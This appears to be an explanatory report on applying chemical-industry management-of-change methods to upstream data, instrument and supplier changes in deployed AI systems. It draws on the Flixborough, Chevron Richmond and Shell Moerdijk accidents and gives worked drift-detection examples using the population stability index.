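# Managing upstream data and supplier changes in deployed AI systems with methods from process safety

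## What management of change is, and how upstream changes reach a deployed AI system

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure that chemical plants and refineries use to review and authorise a change to a hazardous process before anyone makes it. An engineer who wants to fit a different valve, or a manager who wants to buy a different solvent, first writes a proposal, and other people then look for ways the change could hurt someone. The plant makes the change only after someone with the authority to approve it has signed. MOC is part of process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

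AI systems in daily use are also exposed to changes that nobody has reviewed. A hospital's image-reading system or a bank's fraud filter depends on data, instruments, software and services that other organisations run and change for their own reasons. An upstream change is a change to any of these, made outside the AI system. It can alter what the system does even when the hospital or bank has changed nothing.

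### Flixborough

On Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion almost completely demolished a works at Flixborough, in the north of England, that made a raw material for nylon. It killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 others and damaged 1,821 houses in the area, according to the official Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975). The toll would have been much higher on an ordinary working day.

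HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* reports that on 27 March 1974 one of the plant's reactors was found to be cracked and leaking cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol. Managers met the next day and decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a temporary pipe. According to Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, nobody knew why the reactor had cracked, nobody had fully assessed the risks of a bypass, and the pipe was not formally designed or tested. Someone proposed proper supports for the pipe, but the plant never installed them, and a few scaffold poles carried the weight. A minister later read Parliament the Court's finding that the vapour cloud came from the rupture of "an inadequately supported 20 inch diameter dog-leg pipe" (Hansard, 1975).

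The pipe had held for two months. One later theory of why it broke that afternoon is that water came into contact with hot cyclohexane while the plant was starting up. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* (a companion piece to Mundy's, under the same main title) describes work in 2000 by Tim Snee of the Health & Safety Laboratory, which confirmed that the mixture produces a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar. A well-built plant would probably have survived that. If the theory is right, the bypass was strong enough for ordinary running but too weak to survive an unusual startup, and two months of normal operation did not reveal that weakness.

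Before the reactor cracked, staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water over the outside of it. The water contained a treatment additive rich in nitrates, which can crack steel under stress. It seems no one thought of the spray as a change to the reactor. Mundy is not certain that a formal review would have caught the problem, because that might have taken both a chemist who understood the water and an engineer who understood corrosion. Flixborough was short of such people. Its works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and the company had not yet found a successor.

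Kletz (2003) writes in *The Management of Organisational Change* that the explosion and other incidents drew the industry's attention to the control of plant modifications. Companies soon extended the same control to changes in how they ran their processes, but they took several decades longer to extend it to organisational changes, such as an engineer's departure.

### The rule in the United States

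The American version of the procedure dates from 1992. It is paragraph (l) of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), a regulation from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The regulation applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals. Employers there must have a written procedure for managing changes, and must follow it whenever they alter the chemicals, the equipment, the technology or the operating procedures of a process that the regulation covers. The same applies when they alter the site's facilities in a way that affects such a process. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification.

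Before any change, the procedure has to deal with five matters. Suppose a plant wants to clean its vessels with a cheaper solvent:

1. The technical basis for the change. Does the new solvent dissolve the residue, and at what temperature?
2. The impact on safety and health. Does it catch fire more easily than the old one, or attack the rubber seals?
3. Modifications to operating procedures. The operators may need a longer rinse or a lower temperature limit.
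4. The necessary time period. Is this a six-week trial or a permanent switch?
5. Authorisation. Who has to sign?

Before the process restarts, the employer must inform the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects, and train them in it. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the "process safety information", a file that covers the chemicals' hazards, the equipment, and the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and composition.

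If a modification is big enough to require a change in that file, the plant also needs a pre-startup safety review. Before any hazardous chemical goes back into the process, the review must confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, that adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, that the plant has met the MOC requirements, and that every operator has finished training. This second review is needed because the first covered only a proposal, and a lot can be left out when a proposal is built, as with the pipe supports at Flixborough.

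Paragraph (l) is short. It lists the topics to address but leaves the employer to choose the review method and decide what qualifications reviewers need. For the separate hazard analysis that every covered process must have, the same regulation names acceptable methods and sets requirements for the team. One plant can therefore comply with the MOC paragraph by having specialists study a change for a week, while another complies with a one-page form.

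The rule is also written for changes that the employer makes, since only someone who controls the timing can follow an instruction to act "prior to any change." Other paragraphs of the regulation deal with things that arrive from outside. Operating procedures must cover quality control for raw materials, and the employer must make sure that spare parts and maintenance materials suit the process. A plant can sample a delivery before using it, but many users of AI have no equivalent chance to check an upstream change before it takes effect.

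The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75, for sites whose accidents could reach the public. Its text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, follows OSHA's almost word for word, as does section 68.77 on the pre-startup review. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February, would leave both sections unchanged but withdraw or soften much of what the agency added to the wider programme in 2024, including requirements on outside audits and safer technology. EPA justified this partly on the ground that no specific data showed a reduction in accidents. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, objected to the whole proposal in May. CSB (2026) called it "a significant step backwards" and argued that repealing requirements before industry has fully adopted them removes any chance of measuring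 whether they work. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

### From data source to user

A deployed AI system is one that people rely on in real work. It is built around a model, a mathematical function that developers have fitted to a large number of past examples. The model is one step in a longer process. In breast screening, for instance, an X-ray machine takes an image, software inside the machine sharpens it, and a hospital server trims it to a standard size. The model turns the image into a score. A decision threshold, the score above which the output triggers an action, determines whether the programme recalls the woman for more tests, and a booking tool sends the letter. At some point in the process, a radiologist looks at the image and may overrule the model.

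An assistant built on a language model has a different chain. Suppose a hospital runs one to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. The model is probably hosted, meaning that it runs on its supplier's computers and the hospital reaches it over a network. A search program picks passages from a collection of hospital guidelines and sends them to the model with the question. A separate dose calculator does the arithmetic, and the nurse reads the answer.

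Things can change from outside at nearly every link. The cases below are invented, but there is nothing exotic about them.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | A laboratory switches its units for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre | A normal value of 1.0 arrives as 88.4, and the model scores a healthy patient as gravely ill |
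| Measuring instrument | A scanner maker issues software that gives images more contrast | Scores rise slightly for everyone, and the programme recalls more healthy women |
| Coding scheme | A hospital adopts a new edition of its diagnosis codes, without the old code for diabetes | The model's input for diabetes is "no" for every new patient |
| Hosted model | A supplier puts a newer model behind the same name | Answers come back in a different layout, and the program that reads them drops the warnings |
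| Document collection | A pharmacist uploads a draft guideline next to the approved one | The assistant quotes a dose from the draft |
| Tool | The dose calculator starts to return the total per day, where it used to return a single dose | A nurse reads a day's total as one dose |

Only the hosted-model case involves a different model, and even there the hospital has changed nothing. In the other five cases, the model's parameters stay the same.

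The cases also differ in how easy they are to notice. With luck, somebody notices a creatinine of 88 within a day, because no patient has ever had a value that high in the old units. The change in contrast is harder to catch because each image and each score still looks normal.

### Why the output changes when the model has not

A little notation helps here. Write *w* for the patient, *g* for everything that happens between the patient and the model, *f* for the model and *t* for the threshold. The system acts when

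*f*(*g*(*w*)) ≥ *t*.

The developers tested the model *f* and the threshold *t* together with one particular *g*. If a supplier replaces *g* with a slightly different *g*′, the same patient can fall on the other side of the threshold even though *f* and *t* have not changed. The test results apply to the original combination, which is no longer in use.

A small shift in scores can have a large effect near a threshold. Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve, and the programme has set its threshold so that 5% of them exceed it, which leads to 500 unnecessary recalls for every 10,000 healthy women. New scanner software then raises every score by three tenths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of a bell curve's spread). Few people would notice this in a single case, but the share above the threshold rises from 5% to 8.9%, and unnecessary recalls rise from 500 to about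 890. If the software had lowered every score by the same amount, these recalls would have fallen to about 260. The programme might have taken that for good news until someone counted the cancers that had also fallen below the threshold.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt, Golovin and colleagues at Google (2015), is the classic statement of the problem. Technical debt is programmers' slang for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. The paper's principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines all its inputs, and how much it relies on each one depends on what the others supplied during training, so changing one input can change the rest of the model's behaviour. Programmers have good tools for tracing which pieces of code depend on each other. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that comparable tools for data were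 lacking, and that long chains of dependence could build up and be hard to untangle.

Their most useful example is an upstream change that is an improvement. Suppose an input signal has always read too high, and training has fitted the model to that error. If the team that owns the signal corrects it without telling anyone, the model's outputs immediately become wrong. A supplier's assurance that an update is "better" is therefore weak evidence about how the update will affect a downstream system, even when the assurance is true.

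The paper argues from experience and gives no figures for how often such failures happen. It describes a large company, where other teams in the same building might own the inputs. With hosted models, the model itself can now be run by an outside supplier that does not know the user. The mechanism is the same, but asking the supplier about a change is much harder than asking a colleague.

People also find these effects hard to predict because a model can rely on different features of the data than they do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If the camera's maker began cropping pictures more tightly, a person would still recognise the animals easily and would probably approve the change, but the system would lose the snow it relied on.

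### Step changes and drift

All six cases in the table are step changes, in which the unit, the code or the model changes from one day to the next. Drift is a gradual change in inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, with no single moment at which it occurs. For example, inputs drift when the average age of women attending screening rises over ten years, or when an X-ray tube wears. The relationship between inputs and outcomes drifts when fraudsters learn which payments get through, so that a transaction that looked innocent in January is a bad sign by December, even though the data describing it have the same form.

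Drift can cause harm even when the training data included every kind of case. As the National Academies explain, training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases, so errors increase if those cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at another hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Moving the system changes the patient mix in a single step, whereas the same change over several years at one hospital would be drift.

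The difference matters for MOC because the procedure starts when someone proposes a change and fills in a form, and drift happens without a proposal. Drift is common in chemical plants, where pipes corrode and valves stick, but plants have never relied on the change form to catch it. OSHA requires them to inspect and test equipment regularly, correct anything outside acceptable limits, and review the hazard analysis at least every five years. An AI operator who copies only the MOC requirements in paragraph (l) leaves out the part of the regulation that deals with gradual change.

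Step changes and drift can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a scanner maker updates its scanners at forty clinics one by one over six months, each clinic has a step change on a specific date, but the programme's pooled figures change gradually, as they would with drift. Splitting the figures by clinic would reveal the steps. Real drift has no such date, so the operator has to choose a limit in advance and agree that crossing it counts as a change.

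### The steps of the procedure

Applied to upstream changes, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Record what the AI system depends on, and its tested limits: the range of inputs, versions and conditions within which somebody has shown it to work acceptably.
2. Decide which changes need a review and which are harmless enough to skip it.
3. Arrange for suppliers to give notice of their changes.
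4. Watch for the changes that nobody announced, drift included. Once someone has recorded an upstream change, given it an owner and put it through the procedure, it is a change event.
5. Carry out a hazard review, a structured search for the ways in which the change could cause harm, and choose the tests accordingly.
6. Approve or refuse the change, either on its own or under conditions agreed beforehand.
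7. Introduce it in stages, with a rollback ready, meaning a return to the last version known to work.
8. Check from time to time whether the procedure is catching what it should.

A plant engineer would find most of this familiar, apart from steps 3 and 4, which take up far more room than they would in a plant. The engineer usually decides when a change happens and has a design specification to compare it with, but an AI operator may learn of a change after the supplier has made it. According to the National Academies, a machine-learned component's specification is also always incomplete, because the data specify what the component should do and no one can collect data for every possible input. We therefore need to check whether each step still works when the "process" is an AI system.

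## Recording the tested limits and deciding which changes need a review

When a laboratory tells a hospital that it will soon measure creatinine by a new method, someone at the hospital has to work out whether this matters for the AI systems that use the result. This is quick if a document lists those systems, the form in which each one expects the result, and how each one was tested. Without the document, the reviewer has to ask around, and the people who set up the systems may have left. The procedure therefore starts with the hospital writing this record, before anyone proposes a change.

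### What goes into the record

OSHA requires chemical plants to record the safe upper and lower limits for a process and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. Reviewers need this evaluation because they should be more cautious about a 200-degree limit if 210 degrees bursts a vessel than if it spoils a batch. A plant that has lost the original technical information may reconstruct it alongside its hazard analysis.

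OSHA (2006) explained in a letter to a consultant why plants need old design information. The people responsible for a process are often replaced, and anyone considering a modification needs to know what the original designers meant the equipment to do. OSHA therefore expects plants to keep management-of-change (MOC) documents on chemicals and equipment for the life of the process. Plants may discard documents on changes to procedures once the next hazard analysis update, which may be up to five years away, has incorporated them.

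An AI operator needs one entry for each thing the system depends on. The fictional example below is from a hospital whose model estimates each patient's risk of kidney injury and pages a nurse when the risk is high.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dependency | Blood creatinine results from the hospital laboratory |
| Used by | Kidney-injury alert, model version 3.2; a score of 0.70 or more pages the duty nurse |
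| Owner of the feed | Laboratory information manager |
| Owner of this entry | Clinical lead for the alert |
| Version | Enzymatic method; analyser software 8.1; results interface 2.4 |
| Expected format | A number in milligrams per decilitre, with the time of sampling |
| Expected range | 0.2 to 15, with fewer than 1 result in 1,000 outside it |
| Tested limits | Adults on general wards, creatinine from 0.4 to 8.0, enzymatic method |
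| Evidence | Test on 6,200 admissions, January to June 2025: the alert caught 81% of kidney injuries, with four false alerts for each true one |
| Not tested | Children, dialysis patients, results from the Jaffe method |
| If the feed is wrong | Readings too low: missed injuries, which may go unnoticed for days. Readings too high: extra alerts, which nurses notice within a shift |

The expected range is wider than the tested limits. A creatinine of 12 can be genuine, so the feed should accept it, but nobody has shown that the alert works for a patient that ill. If the hospital kept only one range, it would either reject real results or assume that the model works on any result the laboratory sends.

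The entry records the method separately because laboratories commonly measure creatinine in one of two ways. The older one, the Jaffe method, also reacts to some other substances in blood, including glucose, so it can give too high a result in certain patients. Both methods report in milligrams per decilitre, and if a laboratory switched from one to the other, every result would still arrive in the right format and range.

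A list of ranges can also make the testing look more thorough than it was. If the model has ten inputs, sorting each into "high" or "low" gives 1,024 combinations. The 6,200 test admissions would average about six per combination, and some combinations would have fewer because patients are not evenly spread. An 80-year-old with a creatinine of 7 and a very low blood count may be within every recorded limit and still resemble nobody in the test.

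Some entries will have no evidence to list, especially those for components that came inside a bought product. The owner should write "none" under "evidence". A dependency with no evidence has no tested limits, so a reviewer can't clear a change by checking that it stays within those limits.

### Data contracts and AI bills of materials

Two existing kinds of document can fill in parts of this entry. The first is a data contract, a written agreement between the people who produce a data feed and the people who use it, usually kept in a machine-readable file. It specifies the fields, units, permitted values, delivery times and an owner, and often how much notice the producer will give of a change. The Linux Foundation hosts an open format for these files, the Open Data Contract Standard. The user's software can check every delivery against the contract and hold back any that fail.

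A contract of this kind would catch the switch in units from milligrams to micromoles on the first morning, but it would catch a switch to the Jaffe method only if it specified the method. The producer also has to be willing to sign it. A hospital laboratory probably will, but a company that sells a hosted model to thousands of customers has less reason to.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what an AI system contains. The term comes from manufacturing, where it means a parts list. Companies also keep these lists for software, so that when someone finds a security flaw in a widely used component, they can check whether they have it. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements for the AI version, divided into seven groups of fields. One group describes the list itself, and the others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure,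 security and performance indicators.

A change reviewer needs several of these fields, including each model's version, the date of its last update, the outside services the system calls, and how data flows between the parts. Another field records a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes are good evidence that a model file has not changed. However, a hospital that uses a hosted model never sees the file, and the working group tells anyone without access to enter the hash as unknown.

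The fields give much less information about where a system works. The group's purpose was cybersecurity, and its performance indicators include uptime, response time and resistance to manipulation. There are fields for a dataset's average and range and for a model's known limitations, but none for the range of inputs over which somebody has shown the system to work acceptably. The range of a training dataset is a poor substitute, since a model can do badly on cases it saw in training. A supplier also can't list what it doesn't know about, such as the laboratory's method or the software on a clinic's scanner.

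Standards for AI bills of materials are still unsettled in 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the G7 elements are voluntary, while parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will bind companies once they take effect. The G7 elements add to a more general set for all software, which the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) says the general set covers AI software and software that runs as an online service, and that organisations that buy software should ask for bills of materials as well as produce them. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how volunteers added 36 fields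 for AI and datasets to one file format, SPDX, and acknowledges CycloneDX as a credible alternative. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) was still proposing a path towards future standards.

An operator can reasonably ask a supplier for a bill of materials now and copy the versions and dates into its own record, but it will have to add the tested limits itself.

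### Replacement in kind

The MOC rule exempts a replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the design specification, because holding a hazard review for every new gasket would delay routine maintenance. OSHA confirmed in its letter that an employer does not need a file to prove that a particular part was in kind, although the employer's equipment information must still cover every component, including replacements.

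The exemption works only if the specification lists every property that matters. If it leaves one out, two parts can meet the specification and still behave quite differently, and the plant will skip the review that might have found the difference.

In refineries, for example, sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel pipes and gradually thin their walls, which engineers call sulfidation corrosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reports that carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. Before the mid-1980s, refineries commonly bought pipe to standards including ASTM A53B, which set no minimum for silicon. Swapping one length of A53B pipe for another would have counted as a replacement in kind, even though the new length might have worn out many times sooner.

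Most AI components have weaker specifications than pipes. A hosted model that answers questions about drug doses might be required to answer accurately, within two seconds, and in a set layout. Hundreds of models would meet that specification, and they would make different mistakes. The National Academies point out that the specification of a machine-learned component is always incomplete, so "it does the same job" can't be the test for whether a change needs a review.

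A stricter test requires the new item to be identical to the old one in everything that could affect the output. A copy of the same model file passes if its hash matches and it runs on the same software and hardware. A replacement scanner passes if it is the same make and model, has the same software and settings, and a calibration check confirms the match. A newer version of a hosted model never passes, even if it scores higher on public tests. Under this test, many harmless changes will need at least a brief look.

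### The fire at Chevron Richmond

The gap in the pipe standard contributed to a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. On 6 August 2012 a pipe carrying gas oil at about 640°F (338°C) burst, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees. The cloud caught fire about two minutes after the pipe burst. All 19 employees escaped, six with minor injuries. In the following weeks some 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. The account of the causes here comes mainly from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's interim report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), with checks against the final report of 2015.

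The refinery installed the carbon steel pipe in 1976. The material was a reasonable choice because equipment on the line removed hydrogen sulfide, the sulfur compound that attacks steel most aggressively. In 1991 Chevron took this equipment out of service, which removed the reason for using carbon steel. It did so without an MOC review, which OSHA did not require until the following year. A record that listed only the pipe's material and wall thickness would have been the same before and after. This is a strong argument for also recording in each entry the assumptions behind it, such as "carbon steel is adequate because the equipment upstream removes hydrogen sulfide".

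The oil changed too. In 1984 most of the refinery's crude came from Alaska's North Slope, but Chevron then bought more and more from abroad. The percentage of sulfur in its crudes rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012, with a jump of 32% from 1998 to 1999. When the refinery introduced a new crude, it carried out an MOC review that considered general operating issues but did not analyse sulfidation corrosion. The blend stayed below the unit's design limit for total sulfur throughout, and nobody reviewed the overall rise.

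The refinery kept to the reviewers' limit on total sulfur in the blend, but the corrosion rate also depends on which sulfur compounds are present, how the oil flows and how hot it is. The temperature of the oil leaving the column for this line rose from 625°F in 1992 to 680°F in 2002. A reviewer could therefore confirm that each new crude met the sulfur limit without learning whether the pipe could withstand that crude.

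The wall was originally 0.322 inches thick (about 8 mm). By 2002, after 26 years, the section that later burst had lost about 33% of that. Over the next ten years it lost a further 57% of the original thickness near the point of rupture, leaving about a tenth. The average loss rose from 1.3% a year to 5.7% a year. At the earlier rate, more than half the wall would have remained in 2012. Some of the apparent acceleration may reflect where people measured, because the inspector in 2002 measured about a foot from an elbow, while the later figure comes from the area around the rupture.

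The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says the extra sulfur in the crude likely sped up the corrosion, which seems right, but the sulfur alone doesn't explain the burst. The elbow next to the burst section carried the same oil and thinned much less. It contained 0.16% silicon, while the burst section contained 0.01%. Reviewers who looked only at the sulfur might well have concluded that carbon steel could withstand it. To reach the right answer, they needed to know both that the oil had changed and that the specification had no silicon requirement.

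Some of Chevron's staff did know, and the interim report counts at least six recommendations in the ten years before the fire to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with a better steel. In 2002 an employee noticed the higher temperature and recommended more inspection. The unit's inspector followed up, found the thinned section and recommended replacing it at the next scheduled shutdown, in 2007. Managers praised the find as "a save", but at the 2007 shutdown they replaced only the part of the line beyond the pumps, not the thinned section. In 2009 Chevron's corporate specialists called for every component in such lines to be inspected, and before the 2011 shutdown staff again recommended a better steel. The planners turned them down because the available measurements showed that the wall was thick enough to last until the next shutdown.

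Those measurements came mostly from elbows. Inspectors often measure there because turbulence usually wears elbows fastest, but manufacturers generally make elbows from steel with more silicon, which slows this type of corrosion, so they were the wrong place to look. The 2002 measurement of the thinned section was not in the data. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, Chevron's guidelines allowed inspectors to record extra findings only as notes in a "history brief", and the planners worked from the main database. Nobody measured the section again. An AI operator can make the same mistake if it keeps test results in one system and staff complaints and odd findings in another, and shows only the test results to whoever approves changes.

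The interim and final reports agree on the original wall thickness and on the loss of about a third of it by 2002. The interim report counts 24 measuring points and the final report 19, because the final report's figure covers only the eight-inch part of the line. The final report softens the account of the recommendations. The interim report says that management did not implement them, but according to the final report, the unit's manager approved one from 2006, for sensors that would monitor the whole line. Staff then fitted the sensors to a small part of it, the data proved unreliable, and no one carried out the inspection by hand. The sulfur figures come from the interim report, to which the final report refers readers for technical detail.

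Another finding from 2015 concerns a limit that Chevron relaxed. Engineers were supposed to consider replacing a pipe when it thinned to an alert thickness of 0.14 inches. In 2011, measurements suggested that this line would reach that thickness before the next shutdown. Engineers had calculated that one small component could safely thin to 0.036 inches. Chevron applied that number to the whole eight-inch line and lowered the line's alert thickness to 0.1 inches, which made the forecast acceptable. Chevron did not require several people to review such a change. A recorded limit deserves at least as much protection as the equipment, because relaxing it can make many later changes look safe.

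### Comparing with the original baseline

At Richmond, each new crude was a modest change from the one before. The same thing can happen to the inputs of an AI system, and a common statistic for measuring such shifts shows how easily it can escape notice. Analysts in credit scoring have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether this month's applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a model. They sort the values of one variable into bins and compare the share of cases in each:

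PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*).

Here *e* is a bin's share at the baseline, *a* is its current share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all bins. Both factors are positive if a bin's share has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so their product is never below zero. Identical shares give a PSI of 0. By convention, analysts treat a value under 0.1 as stable and one above about 0.25 as a major shift.

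Suppose that a hospital sorts its creatinine results into four bins, each with 25% of patients at the start. Every month, one percentage point of patients moves from bin A to bin B, and the other two bins stay as they are. In the first month, A falls to 24% and B rises to 26%, which gives

PSI = (−0.01) ln(0.24/0.25) + (0.01) ln(0.26/0.25) ≈ 0.0008.

The hospital can make the comparison in two ways as the year goes on.

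| Month | Share in A | Share in B | PSI against the previous month | PSI against the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 22% | 28% | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 19% | 31% | 0.0008 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 16% | 34% | 0.0009 | 0.068 |
| 12 | 13% | 37% | 0.0010 | 0.126 |

An analyst who compares each month with the previous one gets about 0.001 every time and reports twelve stable months. If the analyst compared each month with the original baseline instead, the figure would pass 0.1 in the eleventh month and end the year at about 0.126.

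Adding up the monthly figures doesn't help either, because they come to only 0.0105, a twelfth of the true total. PSI grows roughly with the square of the shift, so measuring a large shift in small steps and adding the results misses most of it. Random variation makes the monthly comparison even less useful. With four bins and *n* patients in each sample, it produces an average PSI of about 6/*n* even when nothing has changed. For a hospital with 300 patients a month, that is 0.02, about twenty times the monthly signal.

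So the baseline has to be the data behind the evidence in the record, which in the fictional entry above is the 6,200 admissions from early 2025. Even with that baseline, the index misses many changes. It compares one variable at a time, so it stays at zero if older and younger patients swap creatinine levels while the overall shares remain the same. It also can't detect a change within a bin. If the top bin is "above 4", a patient whose level goes from 5 to 12 doesn't change the index. Measurements in plants can have a similar problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also reports on a 2002 fire at Chevron's refinery in Salt Lake City, which was caused by a corroded pipe. For the last two years before it failed, the pipe had been hotter than its thermometer could measure.

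The PSI also doesn't indicate whether a shift will cause harm. Suppose the four bins in the example hold the model's scores, and patients in the top bin trigger an alert. The PSI is 0.126 whether the twelve points move from the lowest bin to the next one up or from the third bin to the top one. The first shift changes no decisions, but the second raises the share of patients who trigger an alert from 25% to 37%.

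The conventional limit of 0.1 can also be far too high. If a bell curve shifts by a fraction *d* of its standard deviation without changing shape, the PSI cannot exceed *d*², however many bins the analyst uses. The earlier scanner update caused a shift of 0.3, so its PSI would be at most 0.09 and the change would count as stable, even though it adds nearly 80% to the unnecessary recalls. The PSI can also be large when a change does no harm. If a hospital opens a ward for young people with broken bones, the PSI for age might be very large while the alert works as well as before. The kind of drift that fraudsters cause may not change the PSI at all. To find out about harm, the operator has to look at outputs and outcomes, which is part of detecting unannounced changes.

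The best way to set a PSI limit is therefore to decide what consequence is acceptable and work backwards. If the screening programme decides it can accept at most 600 unnecessary recalls per 10,000, up from the original 500, the bell curve can shift by only about 0.09 of a standard deviation. The corresponding PSI is about 0.008, less than a tenth of the usual limit.

### A triage rule

An operator with a record and a baseline can sort changes quickly. The rule below has three outcomes, with examples from the creatinine entry.

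| Outcome | When it applies | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In kind | Every line of the entry, including its assumptions, is still true | The laboratory replaces a broken analyser with the same model, method and software | The owner adds a dated line to the log |
| Short review | A line changes, but everything stays within the tested limits, a mistake would soon show, and the operator can undo the change | The results interface goes from version 2.4 to 2.5, with the same fields and units | The owner and one colleague rerun stored test cases and compare the outputs |
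| Full review | The change goes outside the tested limits, or could cause serious harm before anyone notices, or nobody knows enough to say | The laboratory moves to the Jaffe method | The operator carries out a hazard review and new tests |

A reviewer should first ask whether anything about a change calls for a full review, because people who start by asking whether it is a replacement in kind tend to find that it is. For the same reason, the person who wants the change should not classify it. If the answer is "we don't know", the change gets a full review. This will often happen when a supplier announces "general improvements" to a hosted model. If this leads to more reviews than the staff can do properly, the better remedy is usually to get more information or test evidence, so that the tested limits cover more of the likely changes.

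The table sorts changes one at a time, which is also what Chevron's reviews of new crudes did. It needs a trigger for accumulated drift, one that calls for a full review even though no single change did. Three conditions seem sensible, and any one of them would be enough:

- A measured quantity has moved further from the original baseline than the limit in its entry.
- Five changes to the same dependency have gone through as in kind or with a short review since the last full one.
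- A year has passed since the last full review.

The numbers five and one are judgements, and an operator whose system can kill people would choose smaller ones. The count is included because some small changes do not affect anything the operator measures.

At Richmond, a trigger set at a 25% rise in sulfur over the 1984 level would have required a full review by 1999 at the latest, because sulfur jumped 32% that year. Removing the hydrogen sulfide equipment in 1991 would have required a full review immediately, because it made a recorded assumption false. It is less certain that the reviews would have saved the pipe. They would have needed a corrosion specialist, and the refinery's managers would have had to act on the specialist's advice, which they repeatedly failed to do after 2002.

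The trigger also needs protection from people who may want to avoid a review. When the PSI approaches its limit, they can bring it down to zero by declaring last month's data the new baseline, without testing anything. Teams should reset the baseline or widen a limit only through a full review with fresh evidence, and they should keep the old values in the record with the date and reason for the change.

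## Getting notice of changes from suppliers

An operator can only sort a change it knows about. A hospital may hear informally about its own laboratory's plans, but it will probably learn about a new hosted model only if the supplier announces it. Chemical plants also depend on their suppliers to tell them about changes. In 2014, a Dutch plant exploded after loading a material whose composition had changed without anyone at the plant noticing.

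### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical works in Moerdijk were restarting a unit after a short stop to replace its catalyst. The catalyst came as small pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. Before using fresh pellets, the operators had to soak and warm them with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that was also one of the plant's raw materials. At about 22:48 a reactor exploded, and a connected vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The blast and burning pellets injured two people working nearby, and debris landed up to 800 metres away. *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) is the official investigation report by the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid).

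Shell believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst because, in a 1977 laboratory test, it had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and seen no reaction. In that test, the liquid completely covered the catalyst pellets. The unit that exploded had a later design, in which liquid trickles over the pellets in a thin film and can leave some of them dry.

The catalyst had changed as well. Around 2000, Shell wanted a second supplier and tested products from three manufacturers. The tests focused on normal production and did not involve ethylbenzene. Shell chose G22-2 and classed it as a "drop-in", meaning that a plant could load it without changing equipment or procedures. The G22-2 it tested contained less than 0.2% chromium(VI), a form of chromium that helps the pellets give up oxygen. The batches delivered to Moerdijk in 2014, the first G22-2 used in this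 unit, contained 4% to 5%.

At around 100°C the ethylbenzene began to react with oxygen from the pellets and release heat. Where the pellets were wet, the liquid carried the heat away. Dry pellets could reach 180°C or more, hot enough for the ethylbenzene to react with the large amounts of copper oxide in the pellets. That reaction produced more heat and a lot of gas. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* reports that the pressure rose from a normal 7 bar to at least 93 bar in about two minutes.

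### What the supplier disclosed and what Shell could have noticed

Shell and the manufacturer had agreed a sales specification that covered the catalyst's total chromium content but not the share that was chromium(VI). A catalyst with 23% chromium might contain less than 0.5% chromium(VI) or as much as 5%. When the manufacturer changed its production process in 2011, the product still met the specification, so the manufacturer did not report the change explicitly. It put the new chromium(VI) figure in the safety data sheet, the hazard document that accompanies a chemical, but Shell missed it.

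The timing of the rise in chromium(VI) is less clear. The main text of the investigation puts the earlier level at 0.1% to 0.2% and dates the rise to 2011, but a table of shipments in an annex lists 2.4% to 3.8% in batches sent to Shell's sister plants in China and Singapore between 2004 and 2010. If the table is right, then years before the manufacturer's change the product already contained much more chromium(VI) than the tested sample, and a notice in 2011 would have described only the last part of the rise.

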